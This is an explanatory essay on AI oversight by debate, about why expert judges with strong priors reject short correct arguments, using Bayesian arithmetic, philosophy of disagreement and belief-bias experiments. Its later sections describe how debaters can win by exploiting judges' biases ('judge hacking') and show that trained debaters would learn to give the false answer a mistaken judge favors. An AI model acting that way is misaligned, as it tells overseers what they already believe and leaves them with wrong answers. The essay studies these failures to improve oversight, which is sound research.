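# Why expert judges reject correct simple arguments, and what that means for overseeing AI by debate

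## How debate is supposed to work, and where the judge's prior belief enters

Debate is a proposed method for training and supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a judge decides which of them is right, and the verdict is the reward used to train them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to oversee systems that know more than they do. Judges usually have some opinion on a question before the debate starts, and expert judges often have a firm one. If that opinion is wrong, the debater with the right answer has to change the judge's mind, sometimes with an argument only a few lines long. Whether people can rely on debate depends partly on how often that succeeds.

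Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Developers need such methods because of a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which they use to train current models. In RLHF, people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward outputs that people rate highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, point out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, compare this to a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson, and who therefore has an incentive to give lazy and incorrect ones.

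Irving and colleagues place such questions at the hardest end of a range of tasks. People can demonstrate the easiest tasks, such as labeling a photograph. They cannot perform some harder ones, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognize when they are done well. The hardest tasks can have answers with flaws too subtle for an unaided person to find, so debate adds a second system with an incentive to find them.

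### From question to reward

A typical debate runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each takes an answer to defend. In many experiments the researchers assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The debater with the correct answer is the honest debater.
3. The debaters exchange short statements over several rounds: reasons, evidence, objections to what the other side has claimed.
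4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, or gives a probability for each answer.
5. The verdict sets the reward. One debater's gain is the other's loss.

The second step is less strict in the 2018 proposal, where debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules don't require anyone to lie.

Michael and colleagues ran the game with people in every role. The debaters had read a short story and the judge had not. Before anyone argued, the judge wrote down a probability for each of two answers to a question about the story. These probabilities were the judge's prior. After each round the judge revised them and then either ended the debate or accepted a small penalty to hear more. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. If the judge ended at 80% for the right answer, the honest debater scored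 log₂ 0.8, about −0.32, and the opponent scored log₂ 0.2, about −2.32. If a judge starts at 5% for the right answer and hears nothing persuasive, the honest debater scores −4.32 and the opponent scores −0.07, so the opponent wins without needing to argue.

When the debaters are AI models, their scores are used to train them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model both write solutions to mathematics problems and play the critic who attacks them, with an optional rebuttal. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes favored the solution, its author received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Human judges are slower and more expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. They also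 note that a finished system can give its answer without a debate. It will still have whatever it learned from the judges' mistakes during training.

Those mistakes are not all equally harmful. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, observe that endorsing a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds reward from good work. That distinction is fair when a judge grades one proposed answer. But when two debaters defend opposite answers, a judge who rejects the right one also rewards the wrong one.

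Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge asks questions until ready to decide. The adviser gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge reads as much per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the adviser openly tries to persuade the judge even when the assigned answer is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. However, a good assistant is right far more often than the consultancy adviser.

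### Why honesty should win

The 2018 paper hypothesizes that debate yields true answers when both sides play optimally, meaning that each makes the most convincing moves available given that the other does too. The hypothesis assumes that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

One of the paper's examples, counting prime numbers, shows why that might be so. Suppose a debater claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The opponent asks for the count up to 50 and the count from 51 to 100. The two counts have to add up to 26, so at least one is false, and the opponent picks a false one and asks for it to be split again. After about seven splits, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime. The debater loses without the judge having to count the primes, because each defense of the false total requires another false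 claim about a smaller range, which is easier to check.

Irving and colleagues generalize this using complexity theory. If both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computation can settle any question in PSPACE, a large class that includes perfect play in games of limited length. A judge who checks a single answer without a debate can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The proof replaces the human judge with an algorithm that answers the last small question, and it assumes that answer is correct. Irving and colleagues say that whether people come close enough to this is an empirical question.

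The paper discusses, under the heading "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?", whether a debater can ever win if the opponent opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. A debate follows a single line of argument, which may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. People are also prone to belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. The paper lists possible remedies, including majority votes, better instructions, training for judges, and learning which questions people judge badly. According to the paper, skilled debaters would also learn to influence the judge's bias, which helps if the bias is easier to reduce than to reinforce, and hurts otherwise.

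In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggested a rough model in which debate acts as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust once someone points out the bias ends up reasoning better than before. A judge with too much confirmation bias accepts misleading evidence and refuses to hear why it misleads, so the best strategy with that judge may be thoroughly dishonest. If this is right, debate should work above some threshold of judge ability and fail below it. They call the threshold only an intuition. There could be a very wide region between where debate clearly fails and where it clearly works, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

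Irving and Askell proposed finding "superjudges" through selection and practice, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had done with forecasters. That project found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals, kept it up for years, and improved with training. Forecasts can be checked against what happens, but a search for superjudges has to start with questions whose answers somebody already knows, and it relies on the skill carrying over to questions whose answers nobody knows.

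### A correct simple argument: the Monty Hall puzzle

A correct simple argument is a short, valid argument that has a true conclusion and that the judge knows enough to follow. The Monty Hall puzzle contains a well-known example.

A contestant faces three closed doors. One, chosen at random, hides a car, and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, must then open one of the other two doors to reveal a goat, choosing at random if both hide goats. He then lets the contestant switch to the remaining closed door. What is the probability that switching wins the car?

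The proof takes three sentences. With probability 1/3 the first pick was the car, and switching loses. With probability 2/3 the first pick was a goat, so the host has to open the door with the other goat, and switching wins the car behind the remaining door. Switching therefore wins two times in three.

The chance is still 2/3 once the contestant has seen a particular door open, though a careful judge might object that the argument so far only averages over many games. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. If the car is behind door 1, the host could have opened either of the other doors and opens door 3 half the time, so this case has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3, so this case has probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The car cannot be behind door 3. Switching is therefore twice as likely to win as to lose, which gives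 it a 2/3 chance of winning.

Most people nevertheless answer 1/2, because two doors are closed, one hides the car, and nothing seems to favor either. That answer would be correct if the host had opened one of the other doors at random and happened to reveal a goat. Even people who know some probability firmly believe the answer is 1/2. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant published the correct answer in 1990, many readers with doctorates wrote in to reject it.

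In a debate over this problem, one side defends 2/3 and the other 1/2, and the judge starts out 95% sure of 1/2. The dishonest debater only has to repeat what the judge already thinks. The honest debater has the proof, but the technique that caught the liar in the primes example no longer helps much, because the dispute has already shrunk to steps the judge can check. The honest debater can only explain the same argument differently, for example with a million doors, where the contestant picks one and the host opens 999,998 others, all hiding goats, leaving one other door closed. This version will convince some judges, but others will reply that two closed doors still mean even odds.

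### Accepting a long wrong argument, rejecting a short right one

Much of the worry about debate concerns judges who accept long, wrong arguments. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that a dishonest debater can often build a large argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate, which they call the obfuscated argument problem. Even a judge who reasons perfectly well can reach the wrong answer this way. In the Monty Hall debate, the correct argument is short and the honest debater knows exactly where the opposing argument fails, but the judge still rejects the correct argument.

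Guarding against one of these failures makes the other more likely. A judge who distrusts clever arguments for surprising conclusions, and falls back on what the field already believes, is fairly safe from long wrong arguments but will also reject a short correct one whenever the field is mistaken.

Early experimenters had good reason to leave short proofs out of their tests. Barnes and colleagues wanted physics questions without a "simple, knock-down argument" for the correct answer, because they were interested in problems that combine several strands of reasoning. Irving and Askell wanted tasks where the definitive argument is longer than the debate allows and where the judge does not know the answer in advance. They reasoned that a task is a poor test of interactive debate if one side can write out a complete proof. These choices suit the study of how debaters hold each other to specific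 claims, but success on questions without short proofs is weak evidence about how a confident judge would respond to a three-sentence proof.

### Why the judge may be an expert

Many debate experiments deliberately use lay judges. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* calls this design sandwiching. A non-expert supervises a more knowledgeable party, and researchers test whether the protocol helps the non-expert reach expert level. The non-expert represents humans supervising an AI system that is beyond anyone's expertise.

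On many real questions, a layperson would be a poor judge. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate on theoretical computer science in which a lay judge who was present throughout misunderstood the question and picked the liar. Barnes and Christiano argue more generally that experts hold concepts that make an argument compact, and that without those concepts the same argument can become too long and unwieldy for anyone to check. Elasky and colleagues note that developers already rely substantially on labels from human experts for training in areas where answers are hard to verify automatically, such as the design of scientific experiments.

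An expert can follow a short argument where a layperson would need a longer one, but the training that teaches the expert the necessary concepts also instills opinions. Most of those opinions are right, and on ordinary questions a strong prior saves time and prevents errors. A strong prior does harm when the experts are wrong and the AI system is right, which is where a more capable system has the most to offer. Irving and Askell caution that domain expertise "may be quite different" from what makes a good judge of debates. They cite evidence that expertise reduces bias, but also that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

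Experts also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists "idiosyncratic priors" among the sources of systematic error in human ratings. Systematic error goes in the same direction each time, so asking again does not average it out. A panel might still average out one judge's quirk, but not a misconception that a whole profession learned from the same textbooks. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* raises the possibility that human judges have blind spots that no amount of feedback can train out, and concedes that these could undermine the whole approach.

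Because training rewards whatever wins, debaters would learn to exploit such blind spots. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe exploiting judges' prior beliefs and biases as a form of judge hacking, which is winning by using the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right. A debater can do this without intending to deceive. In the 2018 version of the game, where debaters choose their own answers, a system trained on the verdicts of judges who cannot be persuaded to abandon 1/2 would learn to answer 1/2. It would keep giving that answer after training, when there is no opponent to object.

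## The arithmetic of a strong prior, and when rejecting a correct argument is reasonable

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence, shows how strong an argument has to be to overcome a judge's prior. It is easiest to use with odds. A judge who gives an answer a 5% probability gives it odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

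The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the answer is true than if it is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence changes how probable the answer is only through this ratio, so an answer that starts out very implausible needs exceptionally strong evidence to become probable.

### How strong the argument has to be

Suppose a judge assigns the true answer a probability of 5%. An argument then needs a likelihood ratio above 19 to make the judge consider that answer more likely than not. Two arguments, with illustrative figures, show how strong an argument that requires.

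The first argument merely sounds good. The judge thinks a debater would come up with something this convincing 90% of the time if the answer were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, which raises the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, or about 14%, so the judge still votes for the wrong answer despite updating correctly.

The second is a proof that the judge can check. The judge expects a proof to pass the check 95% of the time if the answer is true and 1% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 95, so the odds become 95 to 19, or 5 to 1, and the judge ends up about 83% confident that the answer is true.

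The same two arguments have these effects on judges with other priors:

| Prior for the true answer | After the argument that sounds good (ratio 3) | After the checked proof (ratio 95) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99% |
| 20% | 43% | 96% |
| 5% | 14% | 83% |
| 1% | 3% | 49% |

A judge who starts out thinking a claim has a 1% chance of being true is still undecided after checking the proof and finding no errors. No argument can persuade a judge who starts at zero, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero.

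Likelihood ratios multiply when pieces of evidence are independent, so three independent arguments with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 27, enough to raise the judge's probability from 5% to 59%. A debater who puts one argument in three different ways may help a judge who missed the point the first time, but adds no new evidence.

For the proof, the result depends mostly on the judge's 1% estimate of how often a bad proof would get through. If that estimate rises to 5%, the ratio falls to 19 and the judge's confidence reaches only 50%. At 10%, it reaches only 33%. Lowering the other figure from 95% to 80% barely matters, since the judge's confidence still reaches 81%. An AI debater that is very good at making bad proofs look right therefore makes good proofs less convincing too, at least to a judge who knows about this skill and allows for it.

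### When the prior affects the check

So far the judge has used the prior once, at the start, but human judges also use it while they read. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), reviews psychological evidence that people spend more effort examining evidence against their beliefs than evidence for them. They are also better at spotting a fallacy when they disbelieve the conclusion it supports.

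Extra scrutiny does no harm if the judge reports only real errors. Fewer bad proofs pass, so a proof that passes deserves more trust. Scrutiny does harm when it produces false alarms. Short proofs leave out details, and a judge who is sure the conclusion is false may mistake an omission for an error.

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a hostile reading leads the judge to reject 60% of correct proofs and 99.5% of bad ones. A judge who knew this would treat a rejection as weak evidence, with a ratio of about 0.6, and lower their belief in the proof's conclusion from 5% to 3%. But most judges would not know it. A judge who still believes the check rejects only 5% of correct proofs and 99% of bad ones will use a ratio of about 0.05 and fall to roughly 0.3%. A correct proof has then made the judge far more confident in the wrong answer. This judge has counted the prior twice, first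 in deciding that the unclear step was an error and again in combining that supposed error with the original belief.

The honest debater can reply by spelling out the step. However, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognizes it as a flaw. Similarly, repairing an apparent flaw is useful only if the judge recognizes the repair.

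Kelly describes a second way in which people end up keeping the beliefs they already have. They tend to accept the obvious explanation for evidence that fits their beliefs, but when evidence doesn't fit, they look for another explanation and often find one. This can be sound, because how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on what else could explain it. If a judge sees no error in an AI system's proof, the proof may be correct, but an obvious alternative is that the system is good at hiding errors. The judge is much less likely to think of that when the proof supports the answer the judge already favors.

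### The case for resisting

Some resistance to good arguments is sensible. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Slate Star Codex, first posted in 2013), the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Other fringe authors were almost as convincing, but their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of them had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, and by Bayes' rule it should not change the prior.

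Alexander thinks most people are right to reason this way most of the time, because otherwise anyone with a smooth story could talk them into anything. He himself does so mainly with notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also acknowledges that only people without this defense can discover that something basic is wrong.

In a 2018 book, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends the related view that people can know an argument is misleading without being able to find the flaw. According to *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Fantl holds that they can still know this after spending significant time on the argument and finding it compelling. One way to know that an argument is misleading is to lack expertise in the methods it uses. A novice who finds no flaw has learned very little, because a novice would probably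 have missed one. Kelly gives the example of Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible. Zeno's contemporaries almost certainly lacked the mathematics to identify the flaws, but they were right to go on believing that things move.

People who see the same evidence and move further apart may also be reasoning correctly. Psychologists have often treated this effect, called belief polarization, as plainly irrational, but *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that it can follow from Bayes' rule. If the evidence depends only on which hypothesis is true, and two people agree on how probable it is under each hypothesis, they have the same likelihood ratio, so they must move in the same direction whatever their priors. But if the evidence also depends on a third factor, and they disagree about that factor, their ratios can differ and they can move in opposite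 directions.

Their example reinterprets a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies and both groups became surer of their original views. Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime, and believes that most experts probably disagree with her. She also assumes that studies usually get the right result when the expert consensus is right, and that when it is wrong, the researchers' bias makes the results no better than a coin flip. One study for deterrence and one against is therefore more likely if the consensus is wrong. Because Alice thinks the consensus is probably against deterrence, the conflicting studies make her more confident that the death penalty works, and with the probabilities in the example she goes from 80% to about 88%. Bob, whose beliefs are the reverse of hers, goes from 20% to about 12%. Jern and colleagues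 claim only that the results of the original experiment can't rule out this kind of reasoning, not that the participants used it.

They also ran their own experiment, in which 417 people recruited online diagnosed a patient from disease frequencies and two contradictory test results. In one version, but not in the control, the frequencies gave people a good reason to dismiss one of the tests and become more confident in their first diagnosis. When the experimenters pointed out that the two tests could not both be accurate and asked which was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more confident in the first version, against 22% in the control. Without this prompt, the most common response in the first version was to become less confident. Jern and colleagues call this "qualified support" for their account. It suggests that people can reason this way, but it is weak evidence that an expert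 who rejects a proof is doing so.

### What makes a strong prior dogmatic

A strong prior becomes dogmatic when the judge uses it as a reason to ignore evidence. Kelly discusses an argument for doing this that goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke. If a belief is true, any evidence against it is misleading. People should ignore misleading evidence, so anyone with a justified belief may ignore whatever counts against it. Gilbert Harman replies that the belief was justified by the evidence available at the time. Once new evidence arrives, the belief may no longer be justified, in which case ignoring objections to it isn't justified either.

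Kelly adds the test that what it is reasonable to believe should not depend on the order in which someone sees the evidence. When two equally reliable authorities disagree, a dogmatist fails this test by believing whichever one they happen to ask first and dismissing the other. Bayes' rule passes, because multiplying the same likelihood ratios in a different order gives the same result. Alice's reasoning in the death penalty example also passes, since she would end up at 88% whichever study she read first. An expert can apply the test by asking whether they would still believe the textbook answer if they had seen the proof before reading the textbook.

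A judge's reason for rejecting an argument is also revealing. In Kelly's example, Socrates gives Cebes an argument that the soul is immortal, but Cebes doesn't believe that it is. In one version, Cebes says the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw somewhere. In the other, his disbelief makes him look harder, and he finds a real equivocation. He stays unconvinced because of his prior in both versions, but only the second gives him a reason that would also count for someone who didn't share that prior.

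If experts who say they are 95% sure are right only 80% of the time, a judge who knows this should initially give the true answer a 20% chance rather than 5%. The checkable proof would then raise that to 96%. Kelly also argues that people should be less confident in their long-held views once they know how beliefs shape the later search for evidence. An expert's supporting arguments come partly from years of finding fault with the opposing ones.

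A judge still need not give way just because someone disagrees. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, rejects the view that two equally capable people who disagree should each move halfway toward the other's position. Kelly argues that the reasonable response depends on all the evidence, including the original arguments, which one of the two may have assessed better. This justifies a judge in continuing to reject a bad argument they have understood correctly, but it doesn't help a judge who has misread a good proof.

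### When the judge can check the argument

The strongest defenses of resisting an argument apply to people who cannot tell whether it is sound. Suppose a novice would accept 95% of correct proofs and 90% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a novice who starts out 5% confident in a conclusion should be only 5.3% confident after accepting a proof of it. For an expert who would accept 95% of correct proofs but only 1% of bad ones, the ratio is 95, and confidence should rise from 5% to 83%. Ignoring the proof is almost exactly right for the novice but badly wrong for the expert. Fantl's point about expertise therefore works against experts who use his defense in their own field, because their failure to find a flaw is good evidence that there isn't one.

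Dorst's *Rational Polarization* (2023) offers a more ambitious defense, comparing the search for a flaw to the search for a word that completes a string of letters. Finding a word proves that the puzzle has a solution, but someone who doesn't find one may have missed it, so their confidence that a solution exists should fall only a little. Averaged over both outcomes, searching raises that confidence. In the same way, searching for flaws in unwelcome studies can be expected to lower confidence in what those studies support.

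In one of Dorst's models, a person who gives a claim a 25% chance of being true can expect to give it about 24.2% after examining a study in its favor. Standard Bayesian theory rules this out, because anyone who expects to lower their confidence should lower it now. Dorst argues that it can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that people are reasonably unsure how to respond to it. Each examination makes their beliefs more accurate on average, but hundreds of them, all directed at the opposing side's evidence, can shift their beliefs far in one direction.

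The effect depends on the chance of missing a flaw. In Dorst's model, the ambiguity and the predictable drift both disappear if people are certain to find any flaw that exists. People come much closer to that certainty with short proofs than with studies of crime rates. A judge who misreads one step in a hundred has a 97% chance of reading three steps correctly, but only a 37% chance of reading a hundred correctly.

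A strong prior therefore mostly fails to justify rejecting a correct simple argument, with two exceptions. First, a judge who starts at 1% can reasonably remain undecided after one successful check. It then makes sense to have someone else check the proof, because a second check with the same likelihood ratio would take the judge to about 99%, provided the two checkers aren't prone to missing the same errors. Second, a judge may accept every step and still doubt that the proof answers the question. This can happen with the Monty Hall puzzle if the judge hasn't understood that the host knows where the car is. That objection is legitimate, and the honest debater can answer it by going back to the rules. Neither exception covers a judge who has checked the steps, agrees on the question and remains at 5%.

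### What debaters learn from a wrong prior

In training, verdicts become rewards, so a judge's resistance affects what the debaters learn. Suppose, for illustration, that experts start with the right answer on 90% of questions, and that the honest debater wins 95% of those debates and 30% of the debates where the experts start out wrong. The judges' overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%.

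That seems like a good training signal for a debater that cannot tell which questions the experts are wrong about, because its best strategy is honesty. But a capable model can often guess what an expert believes, and on the questions where the experts are wrong, lying wins 70% of the time.

Suppose the debaters choose their own answers, as in the 2018 proposal, and each wins half the time when they choose the same one. On a question where the experts are wrong, a debater whose opponent gives the true answer wins 50% of the time by also giving it and 70% by giving the false one. If the opponent gives the false answer, the debater wins 30% of the time with the true answer and 50% with the false one. Giving the false answer raises the debater's chance of winning by 20 percentage points in both cases, so both debaters learn to give it, and the judge never hears the proof. Where the experts are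 right, the debaters learn to give the true answer for the same reason. After training, the system is correct only on the 90% of questions that the experts already had right.

Average accuracy hides this because it weights each group by its size, while a debater can learn a separate strategy for each. The average can improve as the problem gets worse. If the honest debater's win rate rises to 98% where the experts are right and falls to 10% where they are wrong, overall accuracy rises to 89.2%, but lying now wins 90% of debates in the second group. Debaters have an incentive to be honest in a group only if honesty wins more than half the debates in that group.

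Researchers would hide the problem further if they took their "correct" answers from the same experts, because they would count every win for the experts' mistakes as a success. Measured accuracy in the original example would then be 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%, higher than the true figure. To detect the problem, researchers need to include questions on which the judges are wrong and somebody else has established the right answer, and report those results separately.

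Scoring debaters by the judge's final probability helps a little, because it gives some reward for a good argument that fails to win. Under the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used, an honest debater who moves the judge from 5% to 14% improves from −4.32 to about −2.87. The opponent still scores about −0.21, however, so a debater free to choose sides would prefer the opponent's.

Some evidence suggests that models already lean toward the judge's side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), the experimenters gave judges personas whose opinions tended to conflict with the debater's, such as a vindictive person who favors vigilante justice. When the models could choose a side, they tended to prefer the one that suited the judge's persona over the one that matched their own prior beliefs. Yet they were more persuasive when they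 argued for what they believed. This should help an honest debater who knows the right answer, but only if that debater chooses to defend it.

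## Laboratory experiments on how prior beliefs affect the judging of arguments

A judge who follows Bayes' rule counts a prior belief once. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on whether people count it twice, by also letting it affect how good they think the evidence is. In most of these experiments, students or members of the public judged evidence that was weak, mixed or invented. Fewer tested journal reviewers, scientists or chess players. Another line of research used short logical arguments that are indisputably valid.

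### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Belief perseverance means keeping a belief after learning that the evidence behind it was false. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, demonstrated it with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters told them that they had done well or badly. The experimenters had chosen this feedback in advance, regardless of the students' answers, and later admitted it. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) reports that the students understood and accepted the correction. Yet those told they had succeeded still rated their ability higher than those told they had failed. Observers who watched the whole session, including the correction, also kept their false impressions.

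Anderson and colleagues showed that the same thing happens with general claims. Sixty Stanford undergraduates read two invented case histories, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one. Half of the students read that the successful firefighter liked taking risks, and the other half read that he was cautious. Each student wrote a page explaining the connection between attitude to risk and success, and two thirds of them then learned that the experimenters had made it up. All of the students then predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in five new situations. Among students who had not been corrected, the predicted difference between good and bad firefighters was about 53 percentage points apart between those who had read about a successful risk-taker and those who had read about a successful cautious firefighter. Among students who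 had been corrected, the gap was 37 points, so about 70% of the effect remained.

Anderson and colleagues attribute this partly to the explanations. Once people have worked out why risk-takers would make good firefighters, the claim seems likely even without the cases. A second experiment, in which only some students wrote an explanation, supported this account. The students were not experts, but the same mechanism ought to affect experts. Someone who has taught the accepted answer for years has explained it many times, and those explanations still seem plausible after a proof has refuted the answer.

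Explaining the mistake helps people give up a false belief. Ross and colleagues found that the false self-impressions generally disappeared when the experimenters also described how such impressions persist. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, found something similar with false memories. Their participants watched a video of a theft and then answered leading questions, one of which suggested that a woman's gray jacket had been red. In the first study, with 373 undergraduates, some still endorsed the false details a week after an ordinary debriefing. In the second, with 439 participants, a fuller debriefing that named and described the false details eliminated this effect.

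In the Monty Hall debate, the honest debater could therefore explain why 1/2 looks right as well as prove that the answer is 2/3. But the experimenters had an advantage that no debater has, because they were withdrawing their own evidence and nobody was defending it.

### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

Biased assimilation means rating evidence as stronger when it agrees with what one already believes. The classic demonstration is the 1979 death penalty experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, which Jern and colleagues later reinterpreted. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the original experiment in detail and reports a replication.

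Lord and colleagues selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not, along with criticisms of both. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence as better conducted than the other by 3.1 points on a scale from −8 to 8, while opponents rated it as worse by 1.8 points. Supporters then reported moving 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

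At first, when they had seen only a study's result, both groups of students reported moving toward that result. Supporters of the death penalty moved 0.7 points against it when they learned that a study had found no deterrence. They moved back after reading about the study's methods and the criticisms, which gave them something to object to. An honest debater who adds detail to answer a hostile judge may likewise give the judge more to object to.

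Guess and Coppock's replication, with 118 people recruited online, produced very similar ratings. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.2 points better conducted, and opponents rated it 2.8 points worse. But Guess and Coppock reject the conclusion that the evidence pushed the two groups' beliefs further apart. Everyone in the 1979 experiment read the same mixture of studies, so it had no control group to show how each study affected people's beliefs.

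Guess and Coppock therefore assigned other participants at random to different mixtures. Supporters and opponents both moved toward the evidence. Among people with moderate views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in deterrence by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each study against it lowered belief by about 0.24. Among people with the most extreme views, each study against deterrence lowered belief by 0.31 points, and each study in favor raised it by 0.15, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

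Other researchers had already questioned the polarization result. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, but the polarization on capital punishment appeared in people's own reports of how much their attitudes had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes measured before and after reading the evidence has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people with moderate views occasionally become more extreme after reading mixed evidence. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue, as Jern and colleagues do, that this need not be a mistake, because an unbiased reader could respond in the same way.

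The finding of biased ratings has therefore held up much better than the finding of polarization. People can call a study poor and still move a little toward its conclusion. That may not be enough for debate, because a judge who starts out firmly opposed and moves a quarter of a point is still firmly opposed and votes for the same side.

### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

The death penalty studies had no correct rating, so nobody could say which group judged them badly. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) gave students a task with correct answers. They read syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and had to assume that the premises were true and say whether the conclusion followed. One syllogism was: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore,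 some cigarettes are not addictive. This argument is valid, because if the first premise is true, the inexpensive cigarettes cannot be addictive.

Belief bias appeared in all three experiments. The students, all undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic, accepted these shares of the arguments:

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
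| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The second row shows the closest laboratory counterpart to a judge rejecting a correct simple argument. The students rejected 38% to 54% of the valid arguments whose conclusions they disbelieved, compared with 8% to 14% of those whose conclusions they believed. Their disbelief was mild, since other students had rated the unbelievable conclusions, on average, only about a point below the middle of a seven-point believability scale. In the third experiment, Evans and colleagues stressed twice that only the logic mattered, but the bias remained.

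These figures also give likelihood ratios like those in the arithmetic of a strong prior. In the first experiment, students rejected 54% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and 92% of the invalid ones, so a rejection had a ratio of about 0.6. In the other two experiments, the ratios were 0.4 and 0.5. A rejection should therefore have only roughly halved the odds that the argument was valid. Accepting an argument with an unbelievable conclusion was much stronger evidence, with ratios between 5 and 9. Accepting one with a believable conclusion was almost no evidence of validity, with ratios between 1 and 1.4. If expert judges behave similarly, a verdict that goes against the judge's own prior deserves more weight than one that agrees with it.

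Students were more likely to accept a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion if they mentioned both premises while explaining their answers. In the second experiment, 24 of the 25 students who mentioned both premises accepted the argument, compared with 5 of the 23 who did not. The difference was smaller in the third experiment, at 22 of 33 compared with 12 of 31. Asking judges to restate the premises might therefore help, but the students may also have cited the premises to justify an answer they had reached in some other way.

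The third experiment gave each student two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 students who accepted the first, 9 accepted the second, and of the 16 who rejected the first, 8 accepted the second. Evans and colleagues interpreted this as a conflict between logic and belief within each student, with no sign of separate logical and prejudiced groups. This suggests that a few test questions may not be enough to identify good judges, though 32 students is a small sample. Later work did find that cognitive ability and thinking style made a difference.

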